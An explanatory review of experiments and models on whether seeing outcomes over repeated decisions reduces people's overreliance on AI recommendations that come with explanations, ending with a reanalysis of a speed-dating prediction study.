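# Does seeing outcomes over repeated trials reduce overreliance on explained AI advice?

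## The question and how overreliance on explained advice is measured

AI systems now advise people on matters such as diagnoses, loans and job applicants, while a person makes the final decision. The system often explains its recommendation with highlighted words, a bar chart of the factors that counted, or a paragraph of text. Several experiments have found that people accept a recommendation more readily when it comes with an explanation, even if the recommendation is wrong, although designers provide explanations partly in the hope that they will help people notice the AI's errors. But in many of these experiments, nobody tells the participants which recommendations were wrong. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes find out, for example when a borrower defaults or a biopsy comes back clean. Researchers have far less often tested whether seeing such outcomes over many decisions makes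 explanations less persuasive.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people each judge used-car prices over 16 trials. On each trial, participants saw photographs of a car, its model, year, mileage and equipment, the seller's asking price, and the AI's verdict, such as "Overpriced". Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph of reasons on every trial, and the other half never saw any. After at least 20 seconds, participants chose "Reasonable" or "Overpriced". Three automotive experts had already judged whether each price was reasonable, but participants never learned their answers. With a small change to the design, participants would learn after each choice what the experts had decided and whether the AI was right.

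That added line is *outcome feedback*, which tells the user the correct answer, or what happened, after a decision. *Overreliance* means accepting AI advice that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that overreliance is something people do, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. A person may follow a system without much trusting it, for instance to save time. A *bare recommendation* is AI advice without reasons, and the *acceptance boost* is the rise in acceptance when an explanation is added to it. An AI's *track record* is the set of right and wrong recommendations a user has seen from it so far, though without feedback the user can only guess which were right.

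Two further terms describe what a user might learn from a track record. *Calibration* is matching overall reliance on an AI to how often it is right. *Discrimination* is accepting right advice more often than wrong advice, case by case. Suppose the AI gives verdicts on 16 cars and 12 are right. One buyer accepts 11 of the right verdicts and none of the 4 wrong ones. Another accepts 7 of the right verdicts and all 4 wrong ones. Both are fairly well calibrated, because they accept 69% of the verdicts and the AI is right 75% of the time. But only the first buyer discriminates. The second does worse than chance, accepting 58% of the right verdicts and 100% of the wrong ones.

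### What experimenters count

An overall acceptance rate cannot measure overreliance. Both buyers in the example have the same rate, even though one never overrelied and the other did so at every opportunity. An experimenter has to know which recommendations were wrong and count acceptance of those separately. Acceptance of right recommendations also matters, because a user who rejects everything never overrelies but gets no benefit from the AI.

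Final accuracy can't replace a direct measure of overreliance. In the used-car experiment, the AI was right three times out of four, so anything that made participants follow it more often would raise their accuracy, even if they got no better at spotting its errors. Participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected a correct answer.

Someone who accepts wrong AI advice may have yielded to it or may have reached the same wrong conclusion alone, and counting how often people accept wrong advice doesn't separate the two cases. Many experimenters therefore ask participants for an answer before showing the advice, then let them change their answer. The *switch rate* is how often people move to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured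 whether reliance was appropriate, and 20 of them collected a first answer this way. The reviewers also point out that neither agreement nor switching alone shows whether the person was right to agree or switch.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measured reliance using both the person's first answer and the correct answer. When the person started out wrong and the AI was right, they counted how often the person switched to the correct answer. When the person started out right and the AI was wrong, they counted how often the person kept their answer. People who gave up a correct answer because of the AI's advice overrelied in a strict sense. Neither count includes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

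Asking people for a first answer can change the behavior under study. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 300 people predict, with an AI's help, whether university students would graduate or drop out. Some saw the AI's prediction at once, while others first had to commit to a prediction of their own. Those who committed first accepted wrong AI predictions significantly more often, the opposite of what earlier work had led the researchers to expect. Overreliance rates from one-step and two-step experiments are therefore not directly comparable. Comparing explained and unexplained advice within a single experiment is safer. If participants are randomly assigned to see explanations or not, accidental agreement with the AI should be about equally common in both groups, so subtracting one group's rate from the other's cancels it out.

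Where the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. *Weight of advice* is the share of the distance between a user's first estimate and the AI's estimate that the user moves after seeing the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), a person first estimates 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The person has moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advice, so the weight is 5/13, or about 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it in full. The weight can also fall outside this range. According to *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI (2026)*, it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the advice had been 151, a final answer of 153 would have given a weight of 3.

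Measuring reliance requires the person's first estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) point out in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that a final answer close to the AI's may come from someone who moved a long way toward it or from someone who was already there and did not move. Weight of advice distinguishes these two cases, but not good advice from bad. In the example, the weight is 0.38 whatever the true value is. If the true value is 148, following the advice raised the person's error from 2 to 7. If it is 170, the person's estimate improved and should have moved further toward the advice. Weights therefore also have to be split by whether the advice was right. Since numerical advice is nearly always off by something, experimenters usually plant errors large enough to count as wrong.

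### What explanations do when nobody learns the answer

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. Later results have varied considerably with the task and the measure.

One of the clearer cases of harm comes from hiring. In 2022, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate how well six applicants suited a post as an insurance and finance clerk (*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, 2026). Each participant read the applicant's CV and saw a suitability score from an algorithm. Three of the six scores were accurate, by the standard of a panel of psychology graduates, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. For the inaccurate scores, the researchers skewed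 the bars downward too, so that a strong final grade, for example, might count heavily against the applicant. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV could therefore see that something was wrong.

The explanatory charts had the opposite effect. Participants who saw them stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than participants who did not, while for accurate scores the charts made no significant difference. Participants did respond to the errors, since their ratings differed from inaccurate scores by about 27 points on average and from accurate ones by about 15. The researchers ran this exploratory analysis after their hypothesis about explanations had failed. They measured the distance between the final rating and the algorithm's score but collected no first rating, so there is no way to tell how far any one person moved, though random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair.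 Participants received no feedback. After rating each applicant, they answered questions about trust and went on to the next CV.

The used-car experiment found milder effects. Participants accepted right verdicts 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without, an acceptance boost of 4.7 percentage points. They overrode wrong verdicts 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which is an acceptance boost of 2.3 points on wrong advice. Only the boost on right advice was statistically significant, but the two boosts did not differ reliably from each other, so the results don't establish that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. They also don't establish that explanations left overreliance unchanged, because each participant saw only four wrong verdicts and the confidence interval that Mishra and colleagues report is compatible with an overriding rate from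 about 31% to 44% when explanations are present.

These figures pool two versions of the display, one of which also showed separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. When participants saw only the overall verdict, they overrode wrong advice about 44% of the time, compared with about 40% when the same verdict came with reasons. This gap is slightly larger than the pooled one and in the same direction. Participants received no outcome feedback, which the researchers list as a limitation of the study.

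Schemmer and colleagues found much the same thing in 2023 with 200 people judging whether hotel reviews were fake. They compared AI advice with and without highlights on the words that most influenced the AI's prediction. Among people who started out wrong when the AI was right, the share who switched to the correct answer rose from 30% without highlights to 39% with them. Among those who started out right when the AI was wrong, the share who kept their answer barely changed, at 72% without highlights and 69% with them. Participants got feedback on two training reviews but none on the 16 test reviews. Spillner and colleagues, in the experiment on student dropouts, also compared predictions with and without explanations and found no significant effect of explanations on overreliance. They withheld the answers to avoid influencing trust in the AI and gave participants only a total score at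 the end. That was a sensible precaution for their question, but experiments of this kind remove the experience that might have changed how people used the explanations.

Explanations sometimes help people both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave university students ten logic questions from the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right on six and wrong on four. When the AI was right, students agreed with it 62.5% of the time if they saw only its answer, and 89.2% of the time if they also saw its written explanation. When it was wrong, the share of students who rejected its answer and found the correct one was also higher with the explanation, at 47.5% compared with 27.5%. Some of the remaining students will have rejected the AI's answer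 but picked another wrong one, so these figures don't give an exact rate of overreliance. Each group had only 20 students, but the difference in overall accuracy was large, at 72.5% with explanations and 48.5% without. The researchers mention no feedback between questions.

The same team got a different result with visual puzzles, in which students had to find the missing panel in a pattern. In one version, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could revise at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after the answer but rose after the explanation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument is easier to check against a written problem than against a picture. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in AI model and explanation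 quality, so the cause is unclear.

The finding that explanations make people accept wrong advice more often applies to particular tasks and explanations. In some settings there may be no such increase for feedback to reduce, so an experiment on feedback first has to show that the increase occurs in its own task.

### The comparison that the question requires

Suppose it does exist. Four groups are then needed: bare advice without feedback, explained advice without feedback, bare advice with feedback, and explained advice with feedback. For each, the experimenter measures acceptance of wrong recommendations, subtracts bare from explained to get the boost, and compares the boost with feedback to the boost without it:

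change in boost = (explained − bare, with feedback) − (explained − bare, without feedback)

A negative result means that feedback shrank the boost. The invented figures below show why no shortcut will do.

| Acceptance of wrong advice | Bare | Explained | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Feedback, users grow warier of the AI | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Feedback, users discount the explanations | 48% | 50% | 2 points |
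| Feedback, users come to rely on the AI anyway | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

A fall in overall acceptance does not show that the boost from explanations fell. In both the second and the third row, acceptance in the explained groups falls from 62% to 50%. In the second row, users had learned that the AI errs and accepted less advice with or without explanations, but explanations still added 12 points. An experimenter who ran only the explained groups would see the same fall in both rows and might conclude, wrongly for the second, that feedback had stopped explanations from raising acceptance.

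The last row holds the opposite trap. An AI with a good track record can win people over until they accept its bare recommendations as readily as its explained ones. The boost has nearly vanished, and people accept as much wrong explained advice as they did before. Anyone who wants to know whether feedback reduces overreliance on explained advice needs the level as well as the boost. (The table counts in percentage points, and on another scale, such as odds, the same data can give a different answer.)

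Because the question concerns repeated trials, the comparison also has to cover change over time. If people learn from outcomes, the boost should start out similar in the groups with and without feedback, then shrink in the groups with feedback. Comparing early and late trials in the feedback groups alone would not show whether feedback caused the change, because people also tire, get better at the task, and get used to how the explanations look, even when they never find out the correct answers. The groups without feedback show how much of the change comes from those other causes. The order of the cases also has to vary between participants, or a run of easy cases at the end will look like learning.

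Few experiments come close to this design. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure reliance interaction by interaction and that its development over time remains under-explored. Getting enough data is part of the difficulty. With 240 participants, Mishra and colleagues could expect to detect a difference of 3.7 percentage points in overall accuracy between people with explanations and people without. Dividing the same number of participants into four groups to compare two such differences doubles the statistical uncertainty, so the smallest detectable change would be about 7.4 points. Changes in overreliance are even harder to detect because only the wrong recommendations count. If four of 16 cars come with wrong recommendations, splitting the trials into early and late halves leaves about two per person in each half.

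## What seeing outcomes can teach a user in theory

An experiment with all four groups could show that feedback shrank the acceptance boost without showing what users had learned. If the used-car task showed the experts' verdict after each choice, a buyer who found out that the AI had misjudged a high-mileage van might conclude that the AI errs more often than expected. The same buyer might notice that the AI's reasons focused on the equipment and barely mentioned the mileage, and be wary of such reasons next time. Or the buyer might just learn something about what high-mileage vans are worth. *Learning from Feedback*, a 1991 paper, says more generally that outcome feedback "simultaneously conveys and confounds" different kinds of information.

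Each of these lessons would change reliance in its own way.

| What the user learns | Wrong advice | Right advice | Where the change appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI errs more often than expected | Accepted less | Accepted less | Bare and explained advice |
| Certain explanations tend to go with errors | Accepted less when the explanation looks suspect | Accepted less when the explanation looks suspect, which is rarer | Explained advice only |
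| How to judge the cases | Accepted less | Accepted as often or more | Bare and explained advice, and decisions without the AI |

Only the last two improve discrimination, and only the second is about explanations. A user can learn all three at once, so real data will rarely match a single row.

### Learning how often the AI is right

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a belief in proportion to the evidence. Here the belief is about the AI's accuracy, and a Beta distribution can represent it with two numbers that work like counts of right and wrong recommendations. A user who starts at Beta(8, 2) is as sure of the AI as someone who had already watched it get eight recommendations right and two wrong. The mean of that belief is 8/10, or 0.80. Each outcome then adds one to the matching count:

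mean belief = (starting right count + right recommendations seen) ÷ (total starting count + all recommendations seen)

If five of the next ten recommendations are right and five are wrong, the user's belief moves from Beta(8, 2) to Beta(13, 7), which has a mean of 0.65. The user still expects the AI to be right 65% of the time, even though it was right only half the time in those ten trials, because the starting belief carries as much weight as ten observations. A user who started at Beta(80, 20), which has the same mean but ten times the weight, would come down only to about 0.77.

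People seem to update more slowly than this. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. Participants chose whether to use the AI's answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Their ratings moved in the right direction but at about half the Bayesian rate. At that rate, the user in the example would end up at about 0.725 instead of 0.65. Beliefs also carried over between tasks, even though the AI's accuracy differed between them. A rating 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next.

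Responses to feedback varied widely around the average. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed the data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the ratings did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved at close to the full Bayesian rate, though selecting only ratings that changed is bound to make people look more responsive. Some participants may also have changed their minds slightly without bothering to report it. Everyone in this experiment received feedback and the researchers did not vary explanations, so the results show how a track record changes beliefs but do not test its effect on the acceptance boost.

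Users also depart from the Bayesian rule by often giving failures more weight than successes. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used a Beta model that adds one amount to the success count after a success and a different amount to the failure count after a failure. They fitted it to the trust ratings of 39 people working with simulated drones, and for most of them failures weighed more. With unequal weights, trust eventually settles at the wrong level. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a user counts each failure 2.5 times as heavily as each success, the user's trust settles near 62%, or 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 2.5), however long the track record. The 2026 reanalysis found some support for this asymmetry. Among the models in which beliefs changed, one with separate responses to successes and failures fitted best most often, although simulations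 showed that ten trials are too few to identify such models reliably.

A user who knows exactly how accurate the AI is can still overrely on it. Suppose a user knows that the AI is right 80% of the time, is right only 60% of the time alone, and cannot tell good advice from bad. The user's best policy is to accept every recommendation, including the wrong ones. Feedback can also change what users believe about their own accuracy. Someone who discovers that they are worse at the task than they thought has good reason to rely on the AI more, and will also overrely on it more. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their judgments after advice from an opaque algorithm. Participants received no feedback and showed no learning in the aggregate. The paper proposes future experiments to test whether feedback teaches people the AI's reliability or their own.

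### Trust as a hidden state

The Beta model keeps a running count of everything the user has seen, whereas Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, start from the idea that trust is closer to an emotion, which recent experience can push up or down. In their model, a person is always in a state of low, medium or high trust, which researchers have to infer from the person's choices. On each trial, the person first stays in the same state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend on the present state, the case and the outcome of the previous trial. The person then accepts or rejects the advice, with a probability that depends on the resulting state, the case and the previous outcome. That outcome has four possible values, depending on whether the person accepted or rejected the last recommendation and whether it was right.

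Li and colleagues fitted the model to the choices of 245 people who predicted from short profiles whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 profiles. All participants learned immediately after each decision whether they were correct. The researchers did not study explanations. The model predicted individual choices better than several alternatives, including one in which people weigh costs and benefits using the AI's past accuracy. Its predictions got worse when the researchers removed the previous outcome from either step, which suggests that outcomes affect reliance directly as well as through trust.

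The fitted model has an interesting asymmetry. For a person in the high-trust state who had accepted the last recommendation, the chance of dropping to a lower state was about 15 percentage points higher if that recommendation proved wrong than if it proved right. If the person had rejected the recommendation, the difference was only about 1 point. An error that a trusting user has already caught seems to do little damage to trust. (In the medium state the gap was smaller, with differences of about 12 and 9 points.)

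The two models make different predictions about how users respond to errors after many trials. In the counting model, one error lowers belief in the AI by about 7 percentage points for a user at Beta(8, 2), but by less than 1 point for a user who has reached Beta(80, 20) through long experience. The model therefore predicts that any effect of feedback will level off. In the hidden-state model, the chance of moving between states does not depend on the number of past trials, so a late error can reduce trust as much as an early one, and trust can recover just as quickly. If an experiment measured reliance only at the end, researchers could mistake a temporary drop for lasting caution.

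Li and colleagues warn that their model may not hold where people get no immediate feedback, and they leave explanations to future work. Adding explanations would take more than an extra input, because the model lets features of a case affect whether a user accepts advice but keeps each feature's weight fixed across trials. A simulated user could become warier of the AI in general after repeated errors, but could not learn that one type of explanation had accompanied most of them.

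### Why the boost can change when users treat explanations the same

Suppose that a track record changes nothing but general trust. It would be natural to expect the acceptance boost to stay put, but in percentage points it usually won't. A common model of yes-or-no choices is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens out near 0% and 100%:

chance of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(trust + explanation))

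When trust is 0, the user accepts half of the recommendations given without an explanation. The share is higher when trust is positive and lower when it is negative. The explanation term is 1 when the AI gives reasons and 0 when it doesn't, and these two values never change.

| Trust | Bare | Explained | Boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |

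The boost more than triples as trust falls from 2 to 0, then shrinks by about a third as trust falls from 0 to −2. An experimenter who observed only the first fall would conclude that feedback had strengthened the effect of explanations, and one who observed only the second would conclude that feedback had eroded it, even though users gave explanations exactly the same weight throughout. Whether the effect erodes depends on the scale and on users' starting trust.

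The user with the Beta belief shows how easily this could happen. Assume that this user accepts bare advice at a rate equal to its believed accuracy, which is 80% at first and 65% after the ten outcomes. With the same fixed weight of 1, acceptance of explained advice falls from 92% to 83%. Overreliance on explained advice has fallen, but the boost in acceptance from explanations has risen from about 12 points to about 18.

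Statisticians know that an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure effects. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on a different class of models, uses the term "mechanical" for interactions that come purely from the bend in the logistic curve. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction "removable" if some change of scale makes it disappear. One of their examples is a study of lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither tobacco nor asbestos, the risk was 10.2 times as high for people exposed only to asbestos, 21.7 times as high for those exposed only to tobacco, and 43.1 times as high for those exposed to both. Asbestos thus multiplied the risk by about ten for nonsmokers and about two for smokers, but it added at least as much to smokers' absolute risk as to nonsmokers'. Whether smoking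 weakens the effect of asbestos therefore depends on whether that effect is measured as a ratio or a difference.

Berrington de González and Cox suggest choosing the scale to fit the purpose, which applies here too. Someone deciding whether to deploy an explained AI should use percentage points, because they need to know how many wrong recommendations people will accept. Someone who wants to know whether users have changed how they treat explanations should use log-odds, the scale on which the logistic model adds trust and explanation together. That result still depends on assuming a logistic curve, and a different curve would give a somewhat different answer.

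If explanations raise acceptance without feedback but leave it unchanged or lower it with feedback, the two effects differ on any scale. However, a small boost can be hard to detect. At a trust of −5, users accept 0.7% of unexplained recommendations and 1.8% of explained ones, and few experiments could distinguish this boost of about 1 point from zero. Finding no boost with feedback is therefore convincing evidence that the boost has vanished only if users still accept a fair share of unexplained recommendations and reject a fair share too.

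### Learning which explanations go with errors

A user who learns to spot suspect explanations could reduce overreliance without losing trust in the AI as a whole. How much there is to gain depends on how well the explanations give errors away. Imagine an AI that is right 80% of the time and whose reasons sometimes contain a warning sign, such as no mention of the car's mileage. The sign appears in 60% of explanations for wrong advice and 20% of those for right advice. In 100 recommendations, the user would on average meet the following:

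| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 16 | 12 | 57% |
| Sign absent | 64 | 8 | 89% |

The sign is three times as common in wrong advice as in right advice, but the AI is still right in 57% of the cases that carry it, because right advice is much more common overall. A user who has learned the sign perfectly and rejects every flagged recommendation cuts overreliance from 100% to 40% but makes worse decisions overall. With only two possible answers, that user is correct on 76 cases (64 unflagged cases where the AI is right and 12 flagged cases where it is wrong), compared with 80 for someone who accepts everything.

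The sign helps only a user who knows something about cars, since knowing when to rely on your own judgment is of little use if you can only guess. Suppose the user alone would be right 70% of the time. Without the sign, they should always follow the AI, which is right 80% of the time. With it, they can follow the AI on the 72 unflagged cases and their own judgment on the 28 flagged ones, and get about 84 of the 100 right.

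Learning the sign is hard because errors are scarce. Thirty trials contain about six errors. The sign would typically appear in three or four of them, and in about five of the correct recommendations. By chance, about 18% of users would see the sign in no more than two of their six errors, and could reasonably miss it. Users also don't know in advance what to look for. Suppose the explanations have ten other features that are unrelated to whether the advice is right, each present in a random 20% of cases. There is about a 65% chance that at least one of them appears in three or more of the six errors, which would give many users reason to suspect a meaningless feature.

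People can learn what an AI's signals mean when the signal is strong and errors are common. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of colored dots, then an AI's answer to which color had the most dots, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and learned at once whether they had judged correctly. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so participants could not check the answer themselves and had only the score to go on. Over 50 trials, people who saw an ordinary confidence score got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the share of answers they judged correctly rose from 62% to 86%. They mistook wrong answers for right ones 48% of the time early on and 18% at the end, and their recognition of right answers rose from 72% to 90%.

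The conditions favored learning. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors, and someone who used the confidence score perfectly could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. With the same AI, someone who used the warning sign in the example perfectly could have judged only 70% correctly. The experiment included no explanations, and every group saw a confidence score and received feedback.

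Li and Steyvers also describe the learning with a model that keeps general trust apart from the reading of a signal:

log-odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

After each outcome, the user adjusts both baseline trust in the AI and sensitivity to its confidence, in proportion to how far the outcome differed from what they expected. When the AI is confident but wrong, baseline trust falls, and so does sensitivity, because high confidence was misleading. The same model could describe how users learn from explanations, with the warning sign replacing the confidence score.

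Results from one group in the experiment support the idea that these are separate kinds of learning. The researchers reversed the signal for this group, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In this group 44% failed to learn, compared with under 15% in each of the others. According to the fitted model, those who failed adjusted their baseline trust about as fast as those who succeeded, but barely adjusted their sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Explanations may cause similar trouble, because a fluent and detailed argument for a wrong answer also looks like a reason to believe it. Experiments with chatbots that argue for both right and wrong answers test this more directly.

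### Learning the task itself

Feedback can also make the AI's explanations matter less by making users better at the task. Psychologists had studied this kind of learning for decades before AI advice became common, often using the lens model of Egon Brunswik. In the lens model, a person judges something they can't observe directly, such as a fair price, through a set of cues, such as age, mileage and equipment. The true price depends on the cues in one way, and the person's judgment depends on them in another. The person judges well to the extent that the two patterns agree. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the equation that goes with the model:

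r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

Here r is the correlation between the person's judgments and the true values. G measures how well the person's weights on the cues match the real ones. R_e measures how well the cues predict the true values, and R_s measures how consistently the person applies the weights. C measures anything that a weighted sum misses, and is often close to zero. If the cues predict prices with R_e = 0.79, the average in the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, even a buyer with perfect weights and perfect consistency reaches a correlation of only 0.79. This buyer will still misjudge some cars and may be tempted to change a correct rule.

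Outcomes may not teach people much, partly because an outcome shows that a judgment was off but not which cue misled the person or whether the case was just unusual. Karelaia and Hogarth's paper, the working version of a meta-analysis published in 2008, covers 259 tasks from studies published between 1954 and 2006, none of them about explained AI advice. In the tasks that allowed learning, people had 103 practice trials on average. The correlation between judgments and true values rose by an average of 0.15 when people received outcome feedback, 0.29 when researchers told them how the cues related to the answer, and 0.26 when they received no feedback. The last figure comes from only ten tasks, in which people also started from a lower level. After adjusting for such differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback improved performance, but they found that information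 about the task improved how well and how consistently people weighted the cues.

These are comparisons between studies, so they can't prove that outcomes are useless. Karelaia and Hogarth cite earlier work in which outcome feedback helped when there were only two cues. Li and Steyvers's participants, who had a single strong cue to learn, improved quickly from outcomes alone. Learning from outcomes seems to be difficult when there are several uncertain cues, as there are with most explained advice.

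The lens model also applies to explanations if the features of an explanation are the cues and the user is judging whether the advice is right. The warning sign in the example has a correlation of only 0.36 with error, so if a user relies on that sign alone, their judgments can correlate with the truth at no more than 0.36, even after perfect learning. That is less than half the average predictability in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection. But the lens model does not account for persuasion, because it represents the paragraph of reasons as a set of indicators to weigh, whereas a reader may follow the argument, check it against the photographs, or be wrongly persuaded by it. The model also assumes fixed weights over a run of judgments, so comparing early and late trials can show learning, but the model does not describe how a user adjusts after each outcome.

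Explanations may also speed up learning about the task. A bar chart of how mileage and age affected the AI's verdict resembles the task information that helped people most in the older studies, if the AI weights the cues roughly correctly. In that case, users who see explanations and outcomes could become better judges of cars than users who see outcomes and advice without explanations. They would then reject more wrong recommendations, and the boost that explanations give to wrong advice would shrink even if users had learned nothing about which explanations to distrust. Experimenters could test whether users had become better judges by having everyone judge a final set of cars without the AI.

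## An experiment that varied both feature explanations and outcome feedback

*Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) ran the four-group comparison and added a second kind of explanation. The final version appeared in 2024 as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. The researchers asked 1,511 people to predict, with an AI's help, whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They wanted to know why people often ignore algorithms that outperform them, so they mostly treated a rise in reliance as a good sign. But such a rise can include more overreliance if people follow more of the AI's wrong advice.

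### The task and the six groups

The study had two preregistered experiments, with 800 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific, both online services for recruiting paid participants. The task was the same in both, but the screens looked different. For each couple, participants saw the man's and woman's age and race, their ratings of each other on six qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and a score for how similar their interests were. Participants used a slider to estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the couple would want a second date.

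Participants first judged twelve couples without the AI. They then went through the couples again in the same order, saw the AI's prediction for each, and could revise their own. The first two couples were for practice, so only ten counted. The AI, which combined many decision trees, classified about 79% of couples correctly in cross-validation, a test on couples held out from training.

A third of the participants saw only the AI's prediction. Another third also saw a *global* explanation, a bar chart of the factors that mattered most across all the AI's predictions, such as how attractive the woman was. The rest saw a *local* explanation, a bar chart of the factors that had raised or lowered the prediction for that couple. Half of each group received outcome feedback immediately after each revised prediction, and the other half never learned any outcomes. In the first experiment, the feedback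 screen also showed a score for the participant's prediction next to one for the AI's.

The global chart was identical for every couple, so participants could not tell from the chart itself that a particular prediction was wrong. They could still learn from it which factors to consider. Only the local charts could contain signs that participants might learn to associate with errors.

### Effects on weight of advice

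The main measure was weight of advice, which is how far a participant moved toward the AI's prediction as a share of the initial gap between their predictions. Ahn and colleagues excluded cases where the participant's first prediction was within 15 percentage points of the AI's. The slider moved in steps of 5 points, so at a gap of 15 points, one step changes the weight by a third. They had preregistered a cut-off of 5 points but later raised it, and they also report results for other cut-offs. They standardized the weights separately for each couple, so the effects below are in standard deviations. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

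| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of feedback on bare advice | 0.163 to 0.443 | 0.103 to 0.439 |
| Effect of global explanation, no feedback | 0.009 to 0.289 | −0.078 to 0.257 |
| Effect of local explanation, no feedback | −0.004 to 0.273 | −0.030 to 0.304 |
| Change in the global effect with feedback | −0.237 to 0.159 | −0.286 to 0.188 |
| Change in the local effect with feedback | −0.166 to 0.229 | −0.392 to 0.080 |

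Feedback raised the weight participants gave to advice without explanations by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations raised the weight on advice by half as much or less, and only one of the four intervals for their effect excludes zero. Participants did not seem to find the charts confusing. In eleven of the twelve groups across the two experiments, their average rating for how easy the AI's information was to understand was above 4 on a five-point scale.

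The last two rows concern whether feedback weakens the effect of explanations. Ahn and colleagues had predicted that feedback would raise reliance most when people saw no explanation, which is equivalent to predicting that explanations would raise reliance less when people received feedback. They found no statistically significant interaction, and concluded that feedback and explanations neither reinforced nor replaced each other.

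### Why the results leave room for erosion

The intervals in the last two rows are wide compared with the effect that feedback might have reduced. In the second experiment, local explanations raised weight of advice by about 0.14 standard deviations without feedback, taking the middle of the interval as the best estimate. The estimated change with feedback was about −0.16, enough to eliminate the effect. In the first experiment, the estimated change was slightly positive, at 0.03. Neither change differs reliably from zero, and the two experiments don't clearly disagree.

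Combining the experiments narrows the intervals but doesn't settle the matter. These are the combined results for local explanations at the three alternative cut-offs:

| Smallest gap included | Effect of local explanation, no feedback | Change in that effect with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points (preregistered) | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.149) | −0.09 (−0.188 to 0.018) |
| 10 points | 0.08 (−0.019 to 0.176) | −0.01 (−0.151 to 0.127) |
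| 20 points | 0.15 (0.032 to 0.264) | −0.06 (−0.224 to 0.105) |

At the preregistered cut-off, the best estimate is that feedback removed the whole effect of local explanations. With a cut-off of 10 points, the estimate is that it removed almost none of the effect, and with a cut-off of 20 points, about 40%. All three intervals include both no change and complete removal of the effect. For global explanations, the estimated changes were close to zero at every cut-off, but the intervals are just as wide.

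Ahn and colleagues' study was large by the standards of the field, but the effect of explanations was so small that the study would probably have missed even its complete disappearance. Suppose local explanations add 0.08 standard deviations without feedback and nothing with it. By a rough calculation from the width of the interval at the preregistered cut-off, a study with 1,511 participants would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a significant interaction. If feedback only halved the effect, the study would have needed more than 20,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

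### How one couple affected the next

In an analysis they had not preregistered, Ahn and colleagues also examined how reliance changed over successive trials. They tried to predict a participant's weight of advice for each couple from the weight for the previous couple, the difference between the AI's error and the error of the participant's first prediction for that previous couple, and the product of that weight and that difference. The product captures what happens after someone follows the AI and ends up with a worse prediction.

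Participants who received feedback tended to follow the AI more closely on one couple if they had followed it closely on the previous one (95% interval for the coefficient, 0.061 to 0.172). But if following the AI had made their prediction worse, they relied on it less the next time (−0.298 to −0.086). Neither pattern appeared reliably without feedback. Ahn and colleagues conclude that feedback makes trust grow over time, though bad experiences set it back.

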